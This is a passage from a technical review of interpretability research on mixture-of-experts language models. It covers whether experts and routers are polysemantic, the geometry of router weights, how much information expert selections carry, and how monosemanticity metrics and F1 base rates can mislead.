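These experts clearly specialize in topics narrower than programming or mathematics as a whole. But about 13% of the Java expert's latents concern something else, which would be about 1,200 latents if its set is of average size. The four experts also serve as clear examples in the paper, so their scores don't show how coherent a typical expert is.

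The labels of the other experts suggest more variety. Expert 72's label combines algorithms with exercise and health. Other labels pair Christian theology with role-playing games, string manipulation with recipes, and mechanical engineering with the shapes of plants. By a rough count, 15 of the 128 labels join subjects with no obvious connection. The true number of mixed experts is probably higher, because the language model could use at most nine words per label and was told to leave out minor themes if they didn't all fit.

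Many experts also have a clear role other than covering a subject. A language model sorted the labels into groups and placed 36 experts in groups for the form of the text, for language, or for names and identifiers, including experts for punctuation, corrupted characters and bibliographies. This agrees with Herbst and colleagues' claim that many experts perform an operation rather than cover a field of knowledge. The evidence comes from one layer of one model, and the labels don't reflect the 25% of the variance in the layer's output that the SAE failed to reproduce.

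### How one expert can fit all three results

A hypothetical expert in OLMoE runs on 250,000 of 2 million tokens. On 5,000 of them, it closes LaTeX brackets and adds a large vector to the residual stream. The other 245,000 tokens are of 50 unrelated kinds, and on these it makes smaller but still useful contributions. The 40 passages where its output is largest would all contain LaTeX, so the method of Herbst and colleagues would produce a short, accurate label. The latents that best predict its selection would come from many clusters, as Lasy and colleagues found. Each feature of the layer's output that this expert helps produce could still depend on it more than on any other expert, as in *SAE Interprets MoE*.

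If an expert's usual contributions are more varied than its strongest ones, labels made from the strongest passages should fail to predict most of the cases in which the router selects it. Such labels did perform poorly on OLMoE, which is the closest thing to a direct test of this account. But the scorer was also stricter, so the low scores don't show how much more varied the usual contributions are. Running all three methods on the same experts would show this. Two of the studies used OLMoE and two used Qwen3, but no published comparison has yet matched their results expert by expert.

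Researchers still disagree about whether an expert's many uses amount to a single operation. Herbst and colleagues expect that they often do, which is plausible for experts that complete words or close brackets but less plausible for an expert for algorithms and fitness. That last example is especially informative because it comes from features of the layer's output, so it reflects what the expert contributes and not only which tokens it receives. Comparing an expert's output vectors across its uses could test whether they share one operation. If they do, the expert should promote similar tokens or move the residual stream in similar directions each time.

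The answer matters to anyone who changes a model by editing or removing experts. Lasy and colleagues point to studies in which a model kept most of its coding ability after losing half its experts, and in which disabling a few experts made a model start or stop refusing unsafe requests. These results show that particular experts contribute to a behaviour, but not that they do nothing else, so removing an expert because of its label may damage abilities the label doesn't cover.

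Single experts may be the wrong unit to describe. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, accept that individual experts are polysemantic and instead group tokens by the sequence of experts they pass through. In gpt-oss-20b, tokens whose top-ranked experts matched in each of nine consecutive layers often shared a meaning. One such group contained the English word "overseas" and two Chinese words for it.

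## Does superposition move into the router?

Neurons inside experts may be cleaner than those of a dense layer, while the router still selects the same expert for many unrelated reasons. Saying that a router is "in superposition" could mean that its weight vectors are packed too tightly, that it reads from a residual stream in superposition, or that each of its scores mixes unrelated features. The last of these matters most for interpretability, but it is largely a consequence of having few experts, so it doesn't show that routing moves superposition from the neurons into the router.

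### Overlapping router weights

A router has one weight vector per expert, and an expert's score is the inner product of its vector with the token's residual vector. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router has 128 of these vectors in 2,048 dimensions, so they could all be orthogonal, and the router's own weights need not be in superposition. *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025) proposes a training loss that encourages the vectors to be orthogonal.

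Trained router vectors overlap anyway. In *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) trained two models from the same initial weights, each with 64 experts per layer and a residual stream 1,024 wide. One used a load-balancing loss, and the other balanced the experts by adjusting a bias for each, which sends no balancing gradients to the router's weights. In the three layers they examined, the average cosine similarity between router vectors was 0.57 to 0.63 with the loss and 0.13 to 0.32 without it. The loss changes every expert's router vector on every token, even if the expert didn't run, so all the vectors can acquire a component along the average token.

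This overlap doesn't come from a shortage of dimensions. A component shared by all the vectors adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't change the ranking or the softmax weights. If 64 vectors of equal length all have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with each other, subtracting their average lowers the similarity to −1/63, or about −0.016. The remaining differences are about 30% smaller than they would be at a similarity of 0.2, so the router's scores are closer together. The effect on prediction was small. Perplexity on the training text was 15.09 with the loss and 15.01 without it.

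A router could pack its vectors much more tightly. *MoRE* (2026) describes a router that gives each of $2^r$ experts a different pattern of plus and minus signs in $r$ dimensions, so seven dimensions are enough to choose one of 128 experts. Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, found nothing so extreme in four trained models. After they subtracted the average vector, each router spanned $E-1$ dimensions, the most possible for $E$ experts. This is a weak test of packing because a dimension counts even if the router barely uses it.

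### A mixed input and mixed scores

The residual stream is a stronger candidate for superposition, since it has to carry far more features than it has dimensions. If feature $f$ has strength $a_f$ and direction $w_f$, then the score of an expert with router vector $r_e$ is

$$s_e = r_e \cdot x = \sum_f a_f\,(r_e \cdot w_f).$$

A router vector aimed at one feature also picks up a little of the others. If 100 other features are active at value 1 and point in random directions in 2,048 dimensions, the typical error is $\sqrt{100/2048}$, or about 22% of the signal.

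Such an error matters only if it changes which experts run. Labzin and colleagues prove that the selection stays the same as long as every score changes by less than half the gap between the scores of the last selected expert and the first one left out. This gap can be small. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) kept only the 1,200 strongest of 2,048 directions in the router's input. The top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked one changed on more than 40% of tokens.

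Neurons in dense models read the same kind of stream in the same way, so this interference isn't new to MoE models, and routing did not move it.

Router scores mix features because a layer has far fewer experts than text has topics. To avoid mixing, each score would have to depend on a single feature, but only a very broad feature, such as text being computer code, could account for an expert's whole load. If the load is even, each Qwen3 expert runs on about 6% of tokens. A feature active on 0.1% of tokens can account for at most 1.6% of that load, so an expert would need at least 63 features this rare.

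The counting argument doesn't require the features that share an expert to be unrelated, but empirically they often are. Lasy and colleagues found many clusters of topics behind each expert's selection.

Work by Ahrac and colleagues suggests how one router score can come to mix different kinds of text. Each time an expert processes a token, training on the prediction loss adds a positive or negative multiple of that token's residual vector to the expert's router vector. The router vector therefore becomes a weighted sum of the residual vectors the expert has received. When Ahrac and colleagues replaced the learned router with a running average of each expert's tokens, perplexity was only 2.6% higher than in the bias-balanced model. If an expert receives both recipes and C++ code, the average of its tokens will point partly towards each.

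### How much can one selection convey?

Choosing one of 128 experts conveys at most 7 bits. Choosing eight allows about 1.4 trillion sets, which raises the limit to about 40 bits. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) gives the general limit for choosing $k$ of $E$ experts as $\log_2\binom{E}{k}$ bits per layer. The table applies this limit to the six models that Ye and colleagues studied and shows how much of the residual stream each router can read.

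| Model | Experts selected | Residual width | Largest share the router can read | Bits, top expert only | Bits, whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 2,048 | 6.3% | 7.0 | 40.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 8 of 128 | 4,096 | 3.1% | 7.0 | 40.4 |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 2,048 | 3.1% | 6.0 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 2,048 | 3.1% | 6.0 | 26.2 |
| Granite-4-Tiny | 6 of 62 | 1,536 | 4.0% | 6.0 | 25.9 |
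| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | 2,880 | 1.1% | 5.0 | 15.1 |

Rare features take few bits to encode because they are usually absent. Encoding whether a feature is present takes about 0.08 bits on average if it is active on 1% of tokens, so 40 bits could cover about 500 such features if they were independent. That is far fewer than the million latents researchers have used to describe one layer's output. The routing weights carry some further information, but a single selection must still leave out most of what the stream contains.

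In gpt-oss-20b, one layer's expert selections can convey at most about 15 bits per token, too few to distinguish all 201,088 tokens in the vocabulary, but the limit over all 24 layers is 363 bits. Nuriyev and Kulp estimated the information in each layer's selections separately. Their estimates add up to 206 bits, though the true total is lower because the layers' choices are correlated. A small network still identified 63.1% of tokens from only the experts selected for them, and a transformer that saw the selections for 32 consecutive tokens identified 91.2%.

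### The part of the stream that a router can read

Ye and colleagues use the router's linearity to split the residual vector $h$ exactly into two parts. They find the space spanned by the router's weight vectors and project $h$ onto it. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning that space, then

$$h^{\text{vis}} = VV^\top h, \qquad h^{\text{blind}} = h - h^{\text{vis}}.$$

The visible part alone determines the scores. The blind part is at right angles to every router vector, so it cannot affect which experts run in that layer. The selected experts still process both parts.

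They then trained probes on each part to predict the top-ranked expert in the current and next layers. The approximate accuracies across the six models were as follows.

| Probe reads | Expert in this layer | Expert in next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Visible part | 99% | 35% |
| Blind part | 67% | 65–75% |

Ye and colleagues call the part of a representation that drives routing "control" and the part that doesn't affect it "content". They conclude that one layer's control becomes irrelevant in the next layer, and that experts turn content into the next layer's control.

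The probes support a weaker conclusion. The blind part predicts the current expert 67% of the time even though it can't influence the choice, so a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the part it reads causes the choice. The blind part also gives the probe many more dimensions, up to 1,920 in Qwen3 compared with 128 for the visible part, and Ye and colleagues report no comparison at equal size. The visible part does carry information about the next choice, since its 35% accuracy is well above the 1% to 3% expected from guessing among 32 to 128 experts.

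Their other evidence has a similar problem. Between adjacent layers, the blind part has a cosine similarity of 0.75 to 0.90, while the visible part changes much more. But each layer's router defines a different visible space. If the residual vector stayed the same between two Qwen3 layers whose routers read random, unrelated sets of 128 dimensions, the visible parts would have a similarity of about 0.06 and the blind parts about 0.94. Much of the contrast could therefore come from adjacent routers reading different directions, without any change in the stream.

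Labzin and colleagues examined this apparent rotation by aligning the visible spaces of different layers so that the same tokens matched as closely as possible. A single linear map, shared by all layers, then explained 39% to 71% of the variance in the next layer's visible part, which was 79% to 90% of what separate maps for each pair of layers explained. Without the alignment, a shared map explained only 3% to 22%, so part of the rotation is a change of coordinates.

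They also added a comparison that the original study lacked, between the visible part and an equally sized set of the residual stream's strongest directions. In OLMoE, the strongest directions were easier to predict from one layer to the next, but they recovered only 67% of the selected experts, compared with 99.8% for the visible part. So the visible part contains specific information about routing that a general summary of the same size lacks.

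Routers also rely heavily on the few coordinates of the residual stream with the largest values. A probe using only the top 2% of coordinates predicted the top-ranked expert 31% to 78% of the time in the layers Ye and colleagues tabulated, compared with 6% or less for random coordinates. They call these coordinates causally sufficient for routing, but a probe can't show that. The fragile sixth-ranked choices also suggest that the rest of the selection depends on finer detail.

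Ye and colleagues found that language, position and token identity are mainly in the blind part, especially in the middle layers. They conclude that routing bypasses these surface features. That can't be true of routing as a whole, because Nuriyev and Kulp recovered tokens from it. The two results are compatible if the routing in each middle layer carries little information about the token but the layers together carry a lot, or if most of the information comes from the first and last layers, where Ye and colleagues also found more of it.

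### Do sequences of experts have a single meaning?

Ye and colleagues argue that each layer sorts tokens coarsely and along a different axis, so a few layers together can sort them finely. They therefore describe sequences of experts instead of single ones. They grouped about 10 million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens by their top-ranked experts in nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b. One group contained words for cholesterol, sugar and fat in three languages, and another contained the brand names Adidas, Lenovo and McDonald.

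They also traced 500 colons through all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Colons in Python type annotations, before lists and in times of day followed visibly different routes, which shows that routing depends on context as well as the token. However, the colons came from short texts that other language models wrote for the purpose, and the text around the colon differs in almost every way across the three uses. The evidence is a diagram, with no measure of how well a route predicts a colon's use.

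The claim about meaning rests mainly on the displayed groups. Ye and colleagues describe them as representative of thousands of others, but they did not score a random sample of exact sequences. For their automated scoring, they instead clustered the residual vectors in each layer and grouped tokens that fell into the same clusters across all nine layers. At least 95% of these groups were interpretable, whether the clusters came from the visible part, the blind part or the whole vector. Groups from the visible part contained more varied tokens, which supports the idea that these groups reflect function rather than wording. But the automated scoring doesn't compare sequences with single experts.

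Such a comparison would need to control for group size. A layer of gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts, but there are about 35 trillion possible sequences of experts through nine layers. Almost any sensible scheme makes each group coherent if it divides tokens into enough groups, and a group with only one token is monosemantic by default.

This problem is severe for longer sequences. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2026) followed 7.18 million tokens through a model with 24 layers of 16 experts and found 6.26 million different sequences. At least 5.3 million of these, or about three quarters of the number of tokens, must have been used by only one token. Gu and colleagues emphasize that tokens use a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, which is unavoidable with 7 million tokens and $10^{29}$ possible sequences. They also show sequences that specialize in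 names, punctuation or verbs of speech, but these are again selected examples.

Sequences may still be a better unit than single experts. When Gu and colleagues made neighbouring layers share a router, the model did about as well with 500 permitted sequences as with no restriction. A few hundred sequences would be few enough to describe, and each would contain enough tokens to test whether it has one meaning.

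### Similar hidden states get similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick take a less hopeful view. They argue that specialization comes from the geometry of hidden states, the vectors that enter the router, and not from the router itself. Their first proposition follows from linearity. Let $P$ be the matrix of router weights and $\Pi$ the projection onto the directions in which the hidden states vary most. Then for any two tokens,

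$$\lVert Ph_i - Ph_j\rVert \;\le\; \lVert P\Pi\rVert\,\lVert \Pi(h_i - h_j)\rVert + \text{a remainder},$$

where the remainder is small if the other directions matter little. In words, tokens with similar hidden states get similar scores, and so usually similar experts. The reverse doesn't hold, because hidden states that differ only in the blind part get identical scores. Pairs of tokens in five models followed this pattern: similar states had similar scores, while dissimilar states had either similar or dissimilar ones. The paper's abstract calls similar hidden states both necessary and sufficient for similar expert use, but the proposition and the data support only "sufficient".

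The result explains why experts can appear to specialize in a domain. Mathematical text and ordinary web text have different hidden states, so they tend to go to different experts. But the inputs to different experts are not sharply separated. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) found that the separation between different experts' inputs was about equal to the local variation among one expert's inputs, with a median ratio of 0.97 across six models.

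Training shapes the router and the geometry of the hidden states together, and the choice of experts affects the hidden states of later layers. The proposition identifies where the information for a routing decision comes from, but it doesn't explain how training produced that arrangement of hidden states.

### How load balancing hides what tokens share

The second proposition concerns a direction that all tokens in a batch share. Each hidden state can be written as $h_i = \mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is the shared part and the individual parts $\xi_i$ average to zero. If $\mu$ raised one expert's score more than the others', it would do this for every token and overload that expert. A router that minimizes the load-balancing loss must therefore give $\mu$ almost the same effect on every expert's score, so that $\mu$ does not influence the selection. The proof uses a simplified loss, assumes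 that scores are small, and leaves out the prediction loss, so Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick expect real routers to weaken shared directions without removing them entirely.

Their measurements agree. In gpt-oss-20b, which they say used a load-balancing loss, hidden states become more alike in deeper layers, and the router responds weakly to the main direction those states share. In Trinity Mini, which used a bias instead, the router doesn't suppress that direction. But the model also used a different optimizer, and its hidden states don't become more alike with depth, so its router had less to suppress.

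The proposition allows the router vectors either to have almost no component along $\mu$ or to all have the same one. In both cases $\mu$ changes every score equally, so the selection stays the same. Ahrac and colleagues' controlled comparison is consistent with the second case, because the load-balancing loss gave the router vectors a larger shared component.

This matters for polysemanticity because a shared direction can represent a topic. If a batch contains only medical text, all its tokens share that topic, so balancing the load within the batch discourages the router from using it, and the router has to distribute the tokens by other properties. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that this could explain why models balanced over small batches showed no specialization by topic in earlier experiments. Lasy and colleagues make a similar argument for why unrelated topics end up in the same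 expert.

### Why routing patterns are hard to interpret

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick give three examples in which expert use doesn't follow the subject of the text. The first compares expert use on solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, written by 60 models. For each solution, they took the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the routing. These sets overlapped by about 60% when different models solved the same problem, which was no more than when one model solved different problems. The overlap was considerably higher between two solutions by the same model to the same problem. The style of a solution therefore seems to matter about as much as its content. The 60% is hard to interpret without knowing how large the sets were, since two random sets that each contain three quarters of the experts would also overlap by 60%.

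The second example used pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as whether they asked for an explanation in plain or mathematical language. The model routed both prompts in a pair to nearly the same experts. Once it began to answer, the routing stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and nothing in the prompts indicated which would happen.

The third example is the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, which used almost the same experts to process a difficult exam question as to process a history of Wimbledon. When the researchers kept only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers, chosen using a single handwritten paragraph, the loss on prompts rose by less than 10%, but the loss on generated answers rose substantially. They suspect that, during the prompt, these layers were already preparing the stock phrases with which the model begins its reasoning. ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B,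 which doesn't begin with such phrases, showed no comparable collapse.

They conclude that understanding expert specialization is at least as hard as understanding hidden states. The examples show that subject matter is often the wrong label for an expert, but they don't rule out other labels. For example, an expert in a late layer that runs whenever the model is about to start an analysis would have a clear function, which is the kind of meaning Ye and colleagues expect to find.

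Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *Routes of Reasoning*, tested for functional information directly. They labelled each step in 330 mathematical solutions written by Qwen3-30B-A3B with one of six roles, such as planning, deriving a result or checking earlier work. They trained linear probes to predict the role of the step each token belonged to, and scored the probes by F1 averaged over the six roles.

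| Probe reads | Numbers per token | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Router scores, one layer | 128 | 0.608 |
| Residual stream, one layer | 2,048 | 0.658 |
| Router scores, nine layers | 1,152 | 0.659 |
| Residual stream, nine layers, compressed | 1,152 | 0.657 |

Always guessing the most common role scores 0.096, so routers respond strongly to what the model is doing. When the probes could use a whole passage, they also predicted the role better from router scores than from the words themselves, so phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" don't fully explain the result.

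These results fall between the two views. Router scores carry some information about these roles, but at equal size they are no more informative than the residual stream. The probe also combines all 128 scores, including those of experts that don't run, so it can succeed even if every individual score is polysemantic. Similarly, three polysemantic neurons together could detect the phrase "social security".

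### Did anything move?

If superposition had moved into the router, polysemanticity would have fallen inside experts and risen in routing. Herbst and colleagues provide evidence for the fall, though their scoring method and the extra neurons may explain some of it. There is no comparable evidence for a rise, because a dense model makes no routing decisions. Adding a router to a layer creates new units (in OLMoE, 64 router scores alongside 65,536 neurons), and these scores are polysemantic largely because there are so few of them. It is more accurate to say that routing never separated the features, which were already mixed in the residual stream, because a choice among a few dozen experts is too coarse to separate them.

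Superposition could be said to move into the router if clean neurons required mixed routing. Lasy and colleagues' argument that mixing unrelated topics reduces interference implies such a trade-off. No study has yet shown it by measuring both neurons and routing while varying how mixed the routing is. Herbst and colleagues studied neurons in OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, and Lasy and colleagues studied routing in the same two models, but both models run one eighth of their experts and their routing is about equally mixed, so comparing them can't reveal a trade-off. The trade-off may not exist, since using many more experts, as *Monet* does, could make routing cleaner without making neurons worse.

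Another experiment by Ahrac and colleagues counts against the idea that superposition simply moves from the neurons to the router. They removed the component along an expert's router vector from the input to that expert, and kept the selection and routing weights fixed. In 15 of OLMoE's 16 layers, this raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a typical direction taken from the expert's own weights. Each expert evidently uses the same direction that the router used to select it. If that direction mixes unrelated features, the mixture reaches the expert's neurons too.

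## How can measures of expert monosemanticity mislead?

A measure of monosemanticity usually takes a sample of what an expert receives or produces and scores how coherent the sample is. The score can be high simply because the sample repeats one word, includes only the expert's strongest activations, or is scored with a test that almost any description would pass. An expert with one clear job can also score low if that job is described incorrectly.

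### One token with several uses

The easiest way for an expert to look monosemantic is to specialize in particular tokens. Suppose an expert receives only colons. Of these, 40% come before a type in Python code, as in "a: int", 40% introduce a list, and 20% separate hours from minutes. The tokens are identical, so their entropy, a measure of variety, is zero, and a token-based metric would rate the expert as perfectly monosemantic. A metric based on uses would rate it as nearly as mixed as possible, because the entropy of the three uses is about 1.5 bits and the maximum for three categories is 1.58 bits.

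Neither measure shows what the expert computes. The expert might do separate jobs, such as promoting "int" in code and "30" after "09:". Or it might add the same vector every time, marking that the next words complete the previous ones, while other parts of the model do the rest. Comparing the expert's outputs across the three uses could distinguish these cases.

Two model reports from 2024 made lexical specialization look like the main pattern in routing. The report on OpenMoE, an openly released model, found that a token tended to go to the same experts regardless of context. The Mixtral report looked for experts that preferred particular kinds of text, such as scientific papers or code. According to Lasy and colleagues, it found little variation and concluded that routing follows syntax more closely than topic.

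Later work found that routing depends more on context than OpenMoE's results suggested. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick put the word "apple" in an everyday context and in a coding context and recorded which experts gpt-oss-20b selected. The two sets overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later ones. They found a similar result for a six-token sentence in everyday and medical contexts. They suspect that OpenMoE's routing didn't depend on context because the model had too little training.

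Lasy and colleagues provide broader evidence than these two examples. They predicted gpt-oss-20b's expert selections from the current token alone, from the current and previous tokens, and from SAE latents of the residual stream, which also reflect earlier context. The table gives the F1 scores, averaged over experts.

| Layer | Current token | Current and previous tokens | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|
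| 4 | 0.472 | 0.535 | 0.569 |
| 8 | 0.442 | 0.511 | 0.702 |
| 12 | 0.296 | 0.356 | 0.730 |
| 16 | 0.343 | 0.406 | 0.439 |
| 20 | 0.369 | 0.411 | 0.789 |

In layer 4, two tokens predict routing almost as well as the latents do. In layers 12 and 20, the latents do far better, so much of the routing there depends on wider context. Layer 16 looks like an exception, possibly because its SAE reconstructs the residual stream worst; a probe on the stream's own coordinates scored 0.559 there. Token identity matters more in OLMoE, where the current token alone scored 0.564 in layer 11 and the latents scored 0.740. A description that works in one layer or model may therefore depend more on token identity than an equally successful description elsewhere.

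### Coherent groups of the same word

Ye and colleagues show most clearly that repeated words can be mistaken for shared meaning. At least 95% of their clustered groups of tokens were judged interpretable, whether or not the router could read the part of the residual stream the groups came from. Ye and colleagues then counted the distinct tokens among ten samples from each interpretable group.

| Groups based on | Distinct tokens per ten samples |
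|---|---|
| Part the router can read | 4.3 |
| Part the router cannot read | 1.1 |
| Whole residual vector | 1.4 |

A typical group from the part the router cannot read therefore contained ten copies of the same word. A judge looking for something in common would immediately find that word, so the pass rate couldn't be used to tell a shared word from a shared function.

The paper's abstract describes the groups from the readable part as substantially more monosemantic than those from the whole vector, but the measurements show only that they are more varied and about equally interpretable. Variety does not determine monosemanticity, because ten colons could have three unrelated uses, while four different words could be close synonyms. The counts may also depend on group size, which Ye and colleagues do not report.

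Ratings based only on word lists have the same problem. In their study of cosine-similarity routing, Ternovtsii and Bilak asked three language models to rate the coherence of 2,041 experts in two small MoE models. For each expert, the judges saw the ten tokens most over-represented among its inputs, without any surrounding text. Each judge's ratings correlated at 0.84 to 0.93 between two rounds. But ratings can be this consistent even though the lists don't show how an expert uses a token such as a colon.

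All three judges tended to give higher ratings to experts with narrower vocabularies, although vocabulary breadth explained at most 12% of the variation in ratings. Another measure, how similar an expert's most common tokens are in meaning, explained less than 2% and correlated slightly negatively with the ratings. Two apparently reasonable measures of coherence can therefore rank experts quite differently. The judges also classified 44% to 54% of the experts as syntactic, meaning that they specialized in things like punctuation, suffixes and function words, so a high average rating is not evidence that most experts represent topics.

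Word lists can also hide an expert's second speciality. *SAE Interprets MoE* compared three word clouds for a Qwen3 expert whose output features concern both algorithms and exercise. The first, made from the tokens the expert receives, mostly showed words such as "the", "and" and "of". The second removed the most common words and gave more weight to distinctive ones, but algorithms were still barely visible. The third, made from descriptions of the SAE latents, showed both themes clearly. A word list would show the latent for the comparison operator in a binary search only as "<=", without its context.

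Counting how many of an expert's tokens come from mathematical or legal texts can also mislead. *SAE Interprets MoE* points out that these subject labels apply to whole documents, while the router chooses experts for each token. Every token in a mathematical word problem would count as mathematics, even if most of the problem is an ordinary story. The counts also treat an expert that contributed almost nothing to the layer's output the same as one that supplied most of it.

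### Why the same label can score 0.84 or 0.68

Published scores for expert descriptions depend heavily on the share of test examples that are positive. Herbst and colleagues used 10 positive and 10 negative passages, so a scorer that always answered yes would have an F1 of 0.67, as in the balanced neuron probes. Lasy and colleagues used 15 positive and 85 negative passages. The same scorer would have a precision of 0.15 and a recall of 1, and its F1 would fall to

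$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.15 \times 1}{0.15 + 1} = 0.26.$$

The F1 score of a good description also depends on the mix of positive and negative passages. Suppose a description leads the scorer to accept 80% of positive passages and 10% of negative ones. With 10 of each, the scorer correctly accepts eight positives and wrongly accepts one negative, for an F1 of 0.84. With 15 positives and 85 negatives, it correctly accepts 12 positives and wrongly accepts 8.5 negatives on average, and the F1 falls to 0.68, even though the description is equally informative in both tests.

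The base rate can change which method looks best. Lasy and colleagues report the average precision and recall of three methods on gpt-oss-20b. We can use these averages to infer how often the scorer accepts a negative passage, and then roughly estimate each method's F1 on a balanced test.

| Source of the description | Precision | Recall | Reported F1, 15% positive | Estimated F1, 50% positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
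| RouterInterp | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.495 | 0.72 |
| Whole passages | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.417 | 0.76 |
| Frequent pairs of tokens | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.417 | 0.67 |
| Always yes | 0.15 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.67 |

RouterInterp scores higher when positives are rare because its descriptions produce fewer false detections. On a balanced test, the broader descriptions from whole passages would probably do slightly better. These estimates are approximate because they use averages over experts, but they show that a ranking of methods on one test may not hold on another. Publishing the rates at which the scorer accepts positive and negative passages would let readers calculate F1 for any base rate.

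Besides the base rate, two other differences between the studies prevent their scores from being compared. Lasy and colleagues counted a passage as positive whenever the router had selected the expert, even if the expert contributed little, and their stricter scorer rejected descriptions that matched only the token. Under these conditions, Herbst and colleagues' method scored 0.305 on OLMoE, barely above the 0.26 for always answering yes.

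Even the stricter test may be easier than it looks. Its 15% positive rate roughly matches the share of tokens that an average expert receives in these models, but the expert never runs on any token in the negative passages. If an expert ran independently on one token in eight, it would miss every token of a 32-token passage only 1.4% of the time. Real routing is less random, so such passages are more common, but they are still likely to be unusually different from the expert's normal inputs. Asking the scorer to distinguish selected from unselected tokens in the same passage would be harder and closer to the router's task.

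### When only the strongest activations count

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that the common practice of checking whether a neuron's strongest activations fit its description measures only recall. Recall is the share of the neuron's activations that the description covers. For a neuron that responds to dogs and cats, "pet" and "animal" both have perfect recall, even though "animal" also covers bears and flamingos.

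To test for such errors, Oikarinen and colleagues propose two checks on any measure. One randomly removes half of the labels from a correct concept, making it too narrow, and the other adds labels, making it too broad. A reliable measure should fall in both cases. Only five of the 18 measures they tried passed, including F1 and correlation. However, correlation failed when they calculated it on a mixture of top-activating and random examples, a common way to reduce the work of scoring.

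The pet neuron suggests how such a mixture can go wrong. If its strongest activations are all on dogs, the label "dog" fits every positive example, although it misses the cats. The label "animal" also fits them all, and only a negative example with some other animal would show that it is too broad. If other animals appear in 2% of random passages, ten random negative examples would include no other animals 82% of the time. F1 passes the checks of Oikarinen and colleagues, but it cannot correct for examples missing from the sample.

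The labels that Herbst and colleagues gave to whole experts can have this problem, because they wrote and tested them on passages from each expert's top 40. The hypothetical OLMoE expert closes LaTeX brackets on 5,000 tokens and makes smaller, varied contributions on another 245,000. A label about brackets would score 1 on the strongest passages, but on a random sample of the expert's tokens it would have a recall of 2% and an F1 of at most 0.04.

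It is reasonable to give small contributions less weight if they barely affect the model's predictions. But even if each LaTeX contribution were ten times as large as each of the others, LaTeX would account for only 17% of the expert's total contribution. Reporting the share of the total that a label covers would be fairer than counting every token equally or considering only the top 40 passages.

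A high score also doesn't guarantee that a label describes the right property. Herbst and colleagues' pipeline labelled one OLMoE expert as responding to names and places from non-Western cultures, and the label scored 0.88. After examining the expert more closely, the researchers concluded that it recognizes letter patterns. It responds strongly to fragments such as "iy", "az" and "awa" and promotes similar-looking fragments. One of its example passages is about GuruFocus.com, a website for investors.

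The researchers tested the expert's effect on the output with prompts based on its label, so the test couldn't have revealed the mistake. The prompts mentioned Tokyo, Narendra Modi and Dhaka, which fit both explanations. Prompts that could distinguish between the explanations would include unfamiliar brand names with the same letter patterns and non-Western names without those patterns.

Low scores can be just as misleading. The pipeline described another OLMoE expert as predicting verbs of achievement and overcoming, because a few striking examples contained words such as "defeat" and "prevail". The expert also promoted ordinary verbs such as "call" and "pull", so the scorer rejected nine of the ten positive passages, and the label's F1 was 0.18. An ERNIE expert got the same score because its label required a word like "this" or "that" before an explanation, a pattern that had appeared in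 only 12 of the 20 examples. Both experts may be fairly coherent despite their scores.

### A score based on vocabulary

Herbst and colleagues' vocabulary-based score doesn't depend on written descriptions. Its clusters come from the vectors that convert the model's final state into predictions. Let $P_i(c)$ be the share of the tokens that expert $i$ receives, or promotes, that belong to cluster $c$, and let $Q(c)$ be the average of this share over all the experts in the layer. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions:

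$$S_i = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c P_i(c)\log_2\frac{P_i(c)}{M(c)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\log_2\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)},$$

where $M(c)$ is the average of $P_i(c)$ and $Q(c)$.

This score measures how unusual an expert's vocabulary is, not how many things the expert does. If colons have their own cluster and make up 2% of the layer's average, an expert that receives only colons scores 0.93, whether it does one job or three. OLMoE's expert for closing LaTeX brackets has one of the clearest jobs in the study but scores only 0.065 on the tokens it receives. The score for promoted tokens is more informative about this expert, but it too would miss a difference in function if an expert promoted the same tokens in different contexts.

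Herbst and colleagues correct for chance differences by subtracting the expected score of an expert that draws the same number of tokens at random from $Q$. The correction matters most when there are many clusters. They analysed a million tokens, so an average OLMoE expert received about 125,000. With 5,000 clusters, such an expert would score about 0.007 by chance, and one that received a tenth as many tokens would score about 0.07, slightly more than the LaTeX expert. With 10 clusters, the average expert would score about 0.00001 by chance.

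The baseline probably undercorrects because it draws each token independently. Real text is repetitive, so one expert could receive dozens of similar tokens from a single article about bees. An expert that received an ordinary mixture of text could therefore still score above zero. Drawing whole passages at random would account for this repetition. The average $Q$ also gives every expert equal weight, so a rarely used expert with strange inputs affects it as much as a heavily used one.

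### Which controls would help?

The table lists the main measures used to study monosemanticity in MoE models. The third column gives reasons an expert, neuron or routing decision might look more monosemantic than it is.

| Measure | Level and what it measures | What could inflate it | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per dimension (lower is better) | Expert's hidden space: how tightly it packs features | Leaving features out | Count the features a decoder can recover |
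| One-neuron probe F1 | Neuron: how well it predicts a chosen concept | Unbalanced classes and many candidate experts | Score all tokens and choose neurons on separate data |
| Label score on strongest passages | Expert: what its largest contributions share | Ignoring weaker contributions | Sample the full range of contributions |
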